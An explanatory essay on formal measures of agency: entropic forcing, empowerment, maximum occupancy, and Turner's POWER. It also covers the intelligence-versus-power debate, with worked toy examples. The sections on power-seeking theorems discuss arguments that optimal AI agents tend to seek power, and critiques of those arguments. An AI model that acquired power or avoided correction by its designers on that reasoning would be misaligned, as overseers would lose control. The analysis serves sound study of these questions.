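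A walker in a corridor tosses a fair coin every second and steps left or right. If the coin sends him into a wall, he stays where he is. Ten tosses give 1,024 equally likely paths, so the path entropy is 10 bits wherever he starts. Starting beside a wall changes the paths but not how many there are. Because path entropy is the same everywhere in the corridor, there is no force towards the centre.

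Kappen's proof has the same structure. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, averaged over the places where the system might be by then. With the usual bell-shaped noise acting on a single variable, each step has entropy

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

where ν is the variance of the noise. Gravity and other predictable forces do not appear in this formula, because they change where the next state is likely to be but not how uncertain it is. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, every step adds the same amount and every starting state has the same path entropy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) makes the same general point in another context. Once the starting state is known, random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about the path, so their size determines its entropy.

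This seems to contradict the intuition that an upright pole has more possible futures than a hanging one. That intuition is about where the pole ends up, and small pushes do lead to a wider range of end positions when it starts at the top. But path entropy counts slightly different routes as separate paths even if they end at nearly the same angle, and there are as many paths from the bottom as from the top.

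Kappen allowed several exceptions. His result assumes equally strong noise everywhere, so noise that varies from place to place could create a force, as could walls that end the motion. If the corridor leads to a pit and the walker stops tossing once he falls in, his path entropy over ten tosses is 10 bits far from the pit but only about 4.2 bits one step from it. The force would push him away from the pit. However, Kappen pointed out that objects in the four simulations bounce off the walls. A bounce only replaces a path with its mirror image, so it does not reduce the number of different paths.

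A third exception is a system that is only partly observed. If some of its moving parts are hidden, the next observation may depend on earlier ones as well as the present one, and path entropy is no longer a simple sum of steps. Kappen thought this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. He added that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not said their results depended on hidden parts.

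The last possibility is to treat time as continuous instead of dividing it into steps. Path entropy then becomes infinite, so Kappen replaced it with *relative* entropy, which measures how far the system's behaviour differs from some reference behaviour. Relative entropy can vary with the starting state, so it could produce a force. But the result depends on the reference behaviour chosen, which Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Ortega and Braun's measure similarly depends on the agent's default behaviour.

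*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the idea differently, giving every available future path the same probability, whatever its probability under the system's own dynamics. Of the walker's 1,024 sequences of tosses, only 252 keep him out of the pit if he starts one step away. Counting those equally gives about 8 bits, against 10 bits far from the pit, so this version also pushes him away from the pit. In the nine-room game, this model would spread a group of 90 players evenly over the rooms, with ten going left and eighty going right. This repairs the idea but changes Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula, which uses the probability that the system would actually follow each path.

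Kappen's argument shows that the equation does not explain the behaviour of the discs and the cart unless one of the exceptions applied. They may still have behaved as Wissner-Gross and Freer reported, but if the equation does not explain that behaviour, the simulations are weak evidence for a theory based on it.

### A chute into sixteen rooms

Even if path entropy does produce a force, it measures the variety of possible futures, which is different from control over them. Suppose the nine-room building has a third door at the start, which leads to a chute. Anyone who enters falls at random into one of 16 further rooms and cannot influence which.

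| State | Path entropy, if the player pushes doors at random | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Prize room | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hall | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Chute | 4 bits | 0 bits |

A player who maximises path entropy takes the chute, while one who maximises empowerment goes to the hall, where there are fewer possible endings but the player can choose among them.

A boat that has lost its rudder in a storm may drift to any of a hundred beaches, while a boat tied up in harbour will probably still be there in an hour. The sailor in the storm has more possible futures but much less say in which one happens. The equation favours this sailor, even though Wissner-Gross's phrase "future freedom of action" better describes the one in harbour.

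A defender could reply that control and variety often go together. An upright pole gives the cart many choices, and a person with money and good health has both more choices and more possible futures. Path entropy is therefore a usable sign of control where all places are equally random, but it fails where some are more random than others, because the force then pulls the agent toward the randomness itself.

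### Keeping only the variety an agent controls

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, removed the uncontrolled part. They defined *generalised empowerment* as the most information that a series of actions can carry into a later series of states:

C = max I(A; X | x), over all probability distributions of the actions

Here x is the starting state, A is the series of actions and X is the series of later states. The researcher chooses how long the agent acts, how long to wait afterwards and how much of what follows to include.

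Different choices of when the agent acts and what counts afterwards give different earlier measures. If the agent acts throughout and only the final state counts, the result is ordinary empowerment. If the agent acts only once and the whole path afterwards counts, the result is what Tiomkin and colleagues call a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. It still covers future paths but counts only the differences that the agent's first action makes to them. The hall still scores 3 bits on this measure, and the chute scores zero because nothing the player does there affects the landing. If the agent acts once and only a very distant state counts, the measure is related to the Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast a small disturbance grows.

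To calculate these quantities, Tiomkin and colleagues assumed that the actions and the noise are both small. The capacity is then

C = ½ Σ ln(1 + ρ_i σ_i)

where each ρ_i describes how strongly the later states respond to one independent kind of push, and σ_i is the share of the agent's limited effort that goes into it. The best division puts the most effort where the response is strongest. Kappen's argument does not apply to this measure, because the response to a push varies from place to place even where the noise does not.

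The researchers tried three versions on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, like the one Jung and colleagues used. Each version had a time horizon of only half a second. All three got the pendulum to the top and kept it there. Ordinary empowerment took about 13 seconds, and the other two took about 10 seconds each. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum whose only motor was at the middle joint.

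These results show that controlled variety alone can produce useful behaviour in an agent. They can't show which of the three versions best measures control, since all three led to the same position. The agent also started with the equations of motion, so the pendulum tests don't show whether it could have learned them.

### Occupying as many paths as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) also emphasised variety, but gave the agent a choice over it. Their paper, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the *maximum occupancy principle*, by which an agent tries to follow as many different paths of actions and states as it can over its lifetime. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains that, under this principle, an animal eats so that it can keep exploring, which reverses the usual view that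 curiosity evolved because it helps animals to find rewards.

The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)], added up over all future steps t

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own actions are in state s. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that entropy is the only measure that assigns higher values to rarer steps, changes smoothly, and values a two-step path as the sum of its steps.

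The building with the chute shows what β does. The table gives the probability of each door when α is 1 and γ is almost 1.

| β | Left, to the prize | Right, to the hall | Chute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 32% | 64% |

When β is zero, the agent ignores randomness in the world and chooses doors by how many choices they lead to. When β is 1, it values a random landing as highly as its own choice, and usually takes the chute. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β approximates empowerment, because the agent then prefers predictable results.

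They tested the effect of randomness in a simulated building with four rooms. In one version, an agent in the bottom right room jumped to a random neighbouring spot whatever it did. Agents with a higher β spent more time in that room. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they could not reliably find food in it. Foresight can therefore lead an agent to avoid randomness, but only if the randomness threatens something the agent needs later.

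In the basic version, each room had food in a corner and the agent lost energy with every step. With β at zero, the agent stored energy, visited all four rooms, and headed straight for food when it was running low. It ate without being rewarded for it, because a starved agent has only one path left. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random soon starved.

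In another test, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive learned the same tactic, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The principle also made a pole on a cart sway from side to side, whereas a survival-seeking controller held it nearly still. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin.

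In the simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent can run out of energy, be killed by a cat or let a pole fall too far. Each of these events ends the variety in its behaviour, like the pit in the walker's corridor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that such endings are critical for interesting behaviour. In open space without them, their agent wanders at random. This fits Kappen's remark that walls which end the motion could account for an entropic force.

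In the most surprising test, the agent could open or close a fence around a pet that wandered at random within whatever space it had. The fence was open about half the time with β at zero and nearly all the time with β at 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the second result as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's position counts as part of the agent's own state, so a pet with more room to wander makes the agent's next state less predictable. The agent opens the fence for the same reason that it takes the chute, and it would also open it for a rolling ball.

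*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything and have to act on their beliefs. These agents alternate between looking for food and exploring, depending on how much energy they have and what they believe about their surroundings.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present the principle as a theory of behaviour, though they propose that occupying path space is "a major goal of intelligence". Their comparisons support the theory best when it is used to explain variety, such as why birds keep varying a song they have already learned. The comparisons are less help in defining intelligence, because the researchers added random moves to the survival-seeking mouse until both kinds of mouse lived equally long on average. The mouse that followed the principle therefore did better only in the variety of its behaviour.

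Variety can be useful, since a cat may learn to anticipate a mouse that always runs clockwise. But a surgeon who does an operation the same way every time is no less intelligent than one who varies it for the sake of variety. In the original nine-room game, an agent that follows the principle ends up in every room equally often, so it finds the prize one time in nine, no more often than by choosing a room at random.

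## When a goal favours keeping options open, and when it favours giving them up

People with definite goals keep their options open too. They save money without knowing what they will spend it on, and pay extra for tickets they can change. In most such cases they expect to learn something before they have to choose.

### Before the goal is known

Suppose that only one of the nine rooms is worth anything to the player, who learns which one only after going through the first door into either the hall or the sealed room. If all nine are equally likely, going right succeeds with probability 8/9 and going left with probability 1/9. The player goes right because that gives it the best chance of reaching a goal it does not yet know, even though it places no value on options as such.

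If the sealed room is the right one with probability p, going left succeeds with probability p and going right with probability 1 − p. The two choices are equally good when p is 50%. A player who is 60% sure of the sealed room should go left, even if the hall led to eighty rooms instead of eight.

The player also has to learn which room is worth having before its final choice. If it never learns, it can only guess in the hall. With nine equally likely rooms, it succeeds one time in nine whichever door it takes, so the eight options are worth no more than one. If it has an even chance of learning in time, and the rooms off the hall are equally likely, the break-even point is a 36% chance that the single room is the one worth having.

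Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, models a similar situation as a game in which a person tells an AI agent its goal only after a delay. Until then, the agent does best to maximise its average performance over the goals the person might have. For example, a factory robot's designers can correct its instructions after a mistake, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Turner therefore proposes penalising an agent for changing its ability to do other tasks. In simple simulated worlds, the penalty made agents more careful without stopping them from doing their work, even when the other tasks were random.

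### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also averaged over goals, but used the average to measure how much control a state gives an agent. They called this measure POWER. Roughly, it is the best reward attainable from a state, averaged over a range of possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V\*(s) is the largest total reward an agent starting there can expect. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so staying for ever in a room with a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.7.

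Suppose the player stays for ever in whichever room it enters, and each state's reward is an independent number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sealed room then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such reward. The hall has a POWER of 8/9, because the best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), and here n is 8.

This is the same 8/9 as before because, with rewards spread in this way, the average of the best of eight rewards equals the probability that a ninth is lower than that best. A player who cares only about where it ends up will therefore prefer some room off the hall to the sealed room for 8/9 of possible goals.

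| State | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Chute into 16 random rooms | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Hall with 8 rooms | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| Hall with 16 rooms | 0.94 | 4 bits |

Like empowerment, POWER does not increase with the variety of rooms the chute can lead to, because a player who cannot choose gets only an average room. But doubling the number of rooms off the hall from eight to sixteen adds one bit of empowerment and only 0.05 of POWER, because the best of sixteen rooms is seldom much better than the best of eight.

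POWER also depends on the player's patience. At the start of the game, it is close to 2/3 for a player who cares only about the next step, because that player compares only the hall and the sealed room. It is close to 9/10 for a very patient player, who compares all nine rooms.

### Why most goals favour the larger set

Turner and colleagues then asked how often an agent with an arbitrary goal would choose the action that leaves more options. Their proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the sealed room has the highest reward of the nine, so a patient player should go left. Swapping its reward with that of any of the eight rooms off the hall makes going right better. So if all nine rewards differ, going right is best in eight out of every nine arrangements.

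The general theorem concerns a choice between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. For any assignment of rewards, the action leading to the larger set is then better under at least as many rearrangements of those rewards as it is worse. If the larger set also has an extra outcome that could be the single best one, then for some assignments that action is better under more rearrangements than it is worse.

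The theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. A related result covers agents that discount the future, but it requires both the outcomes and the paths to them to match. Both results assume a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can see exactly which state it is in and always chooses perfectly.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language account of the theory, gives an example from noughts and crosses. In one position, a single move lets the game continue to any of five possible endings, while every other move ends it at once. If each final position has a random reward, the move that continues the game is best for half of all goals, and each of the others is best for a tenth.

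So an agent can keep its options open purely because it is optimising, and it gives them up for the same reason. When the player leaves the hall for the best of the eight rooms, its POWER drops from 0.89 to 0.5, but a player who knows its goal went to the hall so that it could make this move. Turner compares such agents to consumers, who gain money in order to spend it. An agent that maximised POWER itself would stay in the hall for ever if it could, like the empowerment-seeking player.

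The state with more POWER is also not always the better one to enter. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, and a player can stay in a room or move on to the next, but can't go back. One path leads to the first room and another leads straight to the second. The first room has more POWER, at 3/4 against 2/3, because the player can reach all three rooms from it. But two times in three, the best room is one of the last two, and a patient player should then take the path to the second room because going through the first would only cause a delay. Turner and colleagues used a counterexample with these figures to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

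### Equal empowerment, unequal control

POWER and empowerment are both higher in the hall than in the sealed room, but Turner and colleagues found a case where the two measures disagree. It can be described as a journey in which a traveller stops in one of two towns for lunch, then in one of two others for the night. In Eastland, the northern lunch town has a road only to the northern night town, and the southern lunch town only to the southern night town. In Westland, each lunch town has roads to both night towns.

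In both countries, the traveller can reach two towns in one step and two in two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But only in Westland can the traveller have lunch in the north and sleep in the south. If each town has an independent reward between 0 and 1, as before, the best journey is worth 1.23 on average in Eastland and 1.33 in Westland.

The difference arises because ordinary empowerment depends only on where the agent is at the end of the horizon. Turner and colleagues accepted that a measure based on whole paths could correct this. Such a measure gives 1 bit for Eastland, which has two possible paths, and 2 bits for Westland, which has four. Tiomkin and colleagues' generalised empowerment can count paths in this way.

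Turner and colleagues also objected that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. In another of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. POWER converges as the agent becomes more patient, but its user has to choose a probability distribution over goals, which empowerment does not require.

### Which goals, and whose?

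That choice can reverse the ranking. With only one possible goal, POWER measures how well an agent can achieve it. If the agent is certain to want the sealed room, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the sealed room has a POWER of 1 and the hall has a POWER of 0. If the agent wants the sealed room with probability p and otherwise wants one of the rooms off the hall, the sealed room has a POWER of p and the hall has a POWER of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 50%, the same break-even point as before.

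The theorem counts rearrangements, which removes the need to choose a spread, but it gives each one equal weight. Turner and colleagues pointed out that some may be far more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much one can predict while assuming very little about an agent's goals. Comparing left and right would be easy if the hall had a ninth door to the sealed room, because a player who went right could still reach everything on the left, so no goal concerned only with the final room would favour going left. But in most real choices, each option rules out something another would allow.

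One of Tarsney's proofs can be adapted to the nine rooms. Suppose two machines can send the player to a room. The *eraser* lets the player rule out one room and then picks one of the other eight at random. The *booster* draws one of eleven tickets, three for a room the player names and one for each of the other eight.

| Player | Eraser | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Wants one room and no other | 12.5% chance of success | 27% |
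| Dreads one room and likes the rest equally | 100% | 91% |

Ranking the two machines by power cannot predict both choices. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how its goals arose. The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal favours having it, though getting it may still mean giving up or risking too much.

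In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices. He imagines an agent that can either take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day, it compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so it will probably wait. But he denies that this tendency amounts to seeking survival, resources or power.

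His counterexample is a version of Russian roulette. The agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that kills it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with playing and only one begins with safety, so an agent that picks a plan according to random desires and sticks to it will probably play. In this game, the tendency to keep more choices open puts the agent's life at risk.

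Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many plans, but few people try to become one, because it takes time and they might fail. He found another tendency, towards actions that leave less to chance. In an online comment, he noted that plans for gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

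These objections matter most to people who use the theorem to predict what advanced AI will do. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such theorems do little to support fears of an AI catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that some arguments for those fears may depend on technical assumptions about how the systems work.

Turner came to share some of these doubts. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend. Turner objected that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of reward by treating it as what the agent wants. In training, reward is a signal for adjusting a system, which need not end up wanting it. Counting reward functions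 therefore doesn't tell us which goals a trained system will have.

A weaker version of the result holds even when agents don't choose perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli considered agents that range from optimal to random. The result depends on an agent's behaviour changing when its target changes. Suppose that 60% of the time a player heads for the room it wants, and otherwise it picks a door at random. If all nine rooms are equally likely targets, this player goes right 73% of the time. A player who goes left out of habit, whatever the target, has no tendency to go right.

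### Options that cost too much to use

POWER counts the full value of the best available option, with no deduction for finding it. When the player in the hall has to look into rooms to learn their rewards, looking lowers the net reward. The table gives the hall's average value after this deduction, if the player follows the best search rule and may also enter a room without looking.

| Cost of each look | Value of the hall |
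|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.125 or more | 0.50 |

At 0.125 or more, the hall is worth no more than a single room chosen without looking, even though the other seven rooms are still open.

This can change which door the player should choose. Suppose the sealed room is known to be worth 0.75. If looking doesn't reduce the payoff, the player should go right, because the hall is worth 0.89. If each look subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, the player should go left, because even a hall with a thousand rooms would be worth only 0.68. Gallow makes the same point about menus, and observes that it can be rational to prefer a short list somebody else selected.

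An agent may also have options that it can't find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some course of action would lead a person to buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore defined a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows.

Suppose one corridor leads to two rooms with ordinary doors, and another leads to three rooms, two of which are locked with codes too long to guess in a lifetime. For a perfect agent, the three-room corridor has more POWER, at 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that doesn't know the codes can enter only one of the three rooms, so for that agent the corridor's POWER is only 1/2 and the two-room corridor is better. If the agent later learns the codes, the three-room corridor's POWER rises for it, although the building has not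 changed.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

An extra room can be worthless if searching it takes too much effort, but it isn't harmful, because the player can ignore it. An option can do harm when other people respond to the agent having it.

Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and deals with people who can predict its choices perfectly. Yesterday they gave it 100 paperclips if they expected it to hand one back today. Once the agent knows what they predicted, it has no reason to hand one back. They will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it could bind itself in advance to hand one back, it would end up with 99. If it can't, it may even be rational to give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, because on one theory of rational choice an agent that doesn't know the prediction will hand one back, and so end up with nine.

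The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up the freedom to back down can strengthen a person's position in a dispute. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers, here called Ana and Ben, speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the table, Ana's payoff comes first and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
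|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 1 |
| Ana goes straight | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

If neither knows what the other will do, Ana and Ben are in balance when each goes straight one time in four. Each then averages 0.75 whether they swerve or go straight, so neither can gain by changing. They crash one time in sixteen.

Now suppose Ana pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches. Ben can swerve and get 0.6, or go straight and get nothing, so he swerves and Ana gets 1.

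Giving up the wheel lowers Ana's score on all the measures of open options. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, because she can no longer choose between swerving and going straight. If each of the four outcomes had an independent random reward, her POWER would fall from 0.63 to 0.5. Yet for her actual goal, her average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, and she gains an influence over Ben that steering could not give her.

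Whether throwing away her wheel helps Ana depends on what Ben knows and whether he can still swerve. If he doesn't see her do it, he still goes straight one time in four. Her average payoff stays at 0.75, but the risk of a crash rises from one in sixteen to one in four. If he has already thrown away his own wheel, Ana does best to keep hers and swerve. If he knows that she has a spare wheel under the seat, he has much less reason to give way.

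Chicken differs from the nine-room game because Ben's choice depends on what he thinks Ana can still do. The building doesn't change when the player loses an option, and in Turner's noughts and crosses example the opponent replies by a fixed rule. Equating control with open options works, at best, only where nobody else is reacting to those options.

A defender of the equation can reply that throwing away the wheel is itself an option. A driver whose wheel is welded on can't do it, so that driver has less control than Ana had before she threw hers away. This is a good argument for having options but not for keeping them open, because Ana benefits from this option only if she uses it, and using it leaves her nothing more to decide.

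Marriage, which Marcus and Davis used as an example against Wissner-Gross, can work in the same way. A person may be willing to move abroad or give up a job for a partner only if the partner has made it hard for themselves to leave.

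## Telling intelligence from power, 2008 to 2026

One person's control over the future can depend heavily on what other people do, as when a partner agrees to move abroad or another driver swerves. A head of government depends on other people for almost everything. If intelligence is control over the future, winning an election immediately makes a person more intelligent, and losing the next one reverses that.

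In a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson wrote that it was not yet clear what distinguished Yudkowsky's measure, the improbability of doing as well by chance, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. An heir can get the one house in a million that suits her best just by signing the papers, and this counts as about 20 bits of optimisation.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes being told that his definition of intelligence ranked Trump as the most intelligent person. He concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived". He grants that such leaders are clever, but he suspects that extreme power is more closely related to height than to intelligence, if intelligence means something like skill with abstract concepts.

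Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate. His power comes largely from his office, much as an agent's empowerment comes from standing in the hall.

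Stalin is a good counterexample to any definition of intelligence that counts results and ignores position. He is a weaker counterexample to a definition based on skill, because to gain power he had to outmanoeuvre rivals who also held high positions in the party, and persuading and outwitting people takes some ability. It is hard to know how much ability he needed, since a rival might have won if history were rerun. His example is a reason to exclude the power of office from a measure of intelligence, but not to exclude social skill.

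### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky answered Hanson the next day, 28 October 2008, in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that went into making the system. The heir's 20 bits then indicate less intelligence, because she spent a fortune to get them. Yudkowsky had already applied the idea to evolution in *Optimization*. Human engineers could not yet build a butterfly, but he called evolution stupid by human standards because it needs vastly more time and material than they do.

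Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the definition in a 2012 paper on where advanced AI might lead. Both worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2013, MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* gave an argument for the definition. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, but one needs far more resources, the other seems more intelligent. MIRI admitted that the definition was vague, but pointed out that engineers had made progress on self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on whether a car guided by a buried cable would count as self-driving.

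A measure of intelligence has to rank agents correctly. Dividing an agent's score by the resources it uses fails to do so even for the simplest possible agent, one that draws outcomes at random and keeps the best. The best of N draws is typically about a one-in-N outcome, so an agent that makes N draws scores about log₂ N bits.

| Random tries | Optimisation power, in bits (approximate) | Bits per try |
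|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.00002 |

Every row describes the same method, which involves no skill, yet the score with 1,024 tries is about a fiftieth of the score with two. Lucky draws raise the exact averages to 2.2 bits for two tries and 10.8 for 1,024, which makes the fall steeper. Agents that stop early get a better ratio. Someone who works for thirty years on one hard theory will have a poor ratio, because each extra bit means hitting a target half the size, which usually takes more work than the bit before.

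Ignoring cost altogether is no better. As a reader of *Optimization* observed, the winner is then usually exhaustive search, which tries everything.

The definition also leaves open which resources to count. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed extra computing power among the things that might make AI vastly more intelligent than people. Readers objected that hardware is itself a resource, so by the paper's definition, more of it would add optimisation power but not necessarily intelligence. One added that bacteria might count as more intelligent than people, since they achieve much less but also use much less.

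### One input among several

Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labour and machinery. Intelligence would be one of the inputs, and its contribution would be the change in output when intelligence changes and the other inputs stay fixed.

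The hall of the nine-room game can illustrate this. Suppose somebody hides a prize at random in one of the eight rooms. Opening a door costs a coin, and a player who reads clues well can rule out some rooms beforehand. The table gives the chance of finding the prize.

| Player | 1 coin | 2 coins | 4 coins | 8 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out no rooms | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Rules out four rooms | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
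| Rules out six rooms | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A player with four coins who can't read the clues wins as often as a player with one coin who can rule out six rooms, so someone who sees only their win rates can't tell wealth from skill. Comparing players with the same number of coins shows differences in skill, unless they have eight coins, because then they always find the prize however skilled they are.

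The table also shows why a production function doesn't give a single figure for intelligence. Being able to rule out four rooms adds 12.5 percentage points for a player with one coin, 50 for a player with four and nothing for a player with eight. Hanson also acknowledged that, even for people, it is hard to group different tasks and inputs sensibly. He did not see how to do it for every kind of system, or how to decide which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

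In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) conceded that dividing by resources was "very naive" and amounted to handwaving, but he doubted that economics could do better. Economists use market prices to add up unlike inputs, but those prices depend on investors' judgement, which may be foolish. Nobody can therefore use an economy's own prices to measure its intelligence. Information is especially hard to price, because a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. It is also unclear how much resource an essayist uses when she draws on a thousand memories to write one essay.

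Yudkowsky suggested that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. A mind that gets better results than another with the same resources is more intelligent, but if it had more resources, the two may have no definite order. Evolution had about 3.85 billion years and, by his estimate, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He was confident that human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would produce something far superior to biology, so he could still rank them above evolution.

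This brings Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions closer together than their exchange suggests. Hanson's production function requires comparing players with the same number of coins, and Yudkowsky's partial ordering allows it. Such comparisons also resolve the Stalin case, since we would compare him only with others who held the same office. The drawback is that many pairs can't be ranked, including most pairs of a dictator and a physicist.

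### Comparing an agent with blind search

A more recent measure avoids the trouble with random search. The consciousness researcher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin want to compare intelligence across all living things, including those without brains. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare what an agent spends to reach a goal with what a blind searcher would spend:

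K = log₁₀ (average cost of blind search / average cost of the agent's search)

An agent that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point, about 3.32 bits, means another tenfold saving over blind search. The blind searcher must have the same possible moves, costs and constraints as the agent. This removes much of the advantage of power, because the measure compares a billionaire with an equally rich person who spends at random.

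K correctly gives random search a score of 0. A blind searcher needs N tries on average to find a one-in-N outcome, so an agent that also takes N tries has done no better than chance, whether N is 2 or 1,024. When effort is measured by the number of tries, K is optimisation power minus the logarithm of that number, whereas Yudkowsky's measure used division.

The difference matters in one of his own examples, in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but he suspected that the 80-bit mind was better designed. If testing one candidate solution takes one operation, blind search would need about 1.1 trillion operations to reach 40 bits, so the 40-bit mind is hardly better than guessing. Blind search would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 80 bits, so the 80-bit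 mind is roughly 600 billion times as efficient as guessing.

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated K for two organisms. The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* follows a chemical signal to food about ten cell lengths away. Drifting there at random would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, whereas the amoeba takes about 100. This makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance, and its K is about 2.2. Another equally standard formula for random motion halves the drift time and lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.

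Their other case is a planarian flatworm. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most of these worms within three days, but by day 37 the worms that stay in it have grown new heads that tolerate barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the old and new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten transcripts, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. That gives the worm a K of about 21, or 70 bits.

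They describe this estimate as conservative, but it depends on the number ten, which they assumed rather than measured. If three genes were enough, the calculation would give the blind searcher about 110 years and the worm a K of about 3. If many different combinations worked, K would be lower still. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model", the description of the blind searcher, and consider it a virtue that researchers have to state their assumptions to use the measure. That is reasonable, but the gap between the amoeba's 2 and the worm's 21 may be due more to those assumptions than to differences between the organisms.

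An agent's K can also reflect work done elsewhere. If somebody hides a prize in one of nine rooms, a blind searcher who forgets where it has looked needs nine looks on average. A player who works out the room from clues needs only one, as does a player who reads its number off a card, so both have a K of 0.95. The worm might owe its recovery to a general response to poison that evolved long ago. Yudkowsky's other suggestion, to account for earlier optimisation, was meant for cases like these, but nobody knows how to add up the earlier optimisation in a worm.

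### Ability without reach

A system's power can be greater or less than its intelligence. Deep Blue chose chess moves, but a person moved the pieces. In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved the pieces for it. Another asked how anyone would then distinguish it from a heavy metal box, and a third said that a tree near their home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate.

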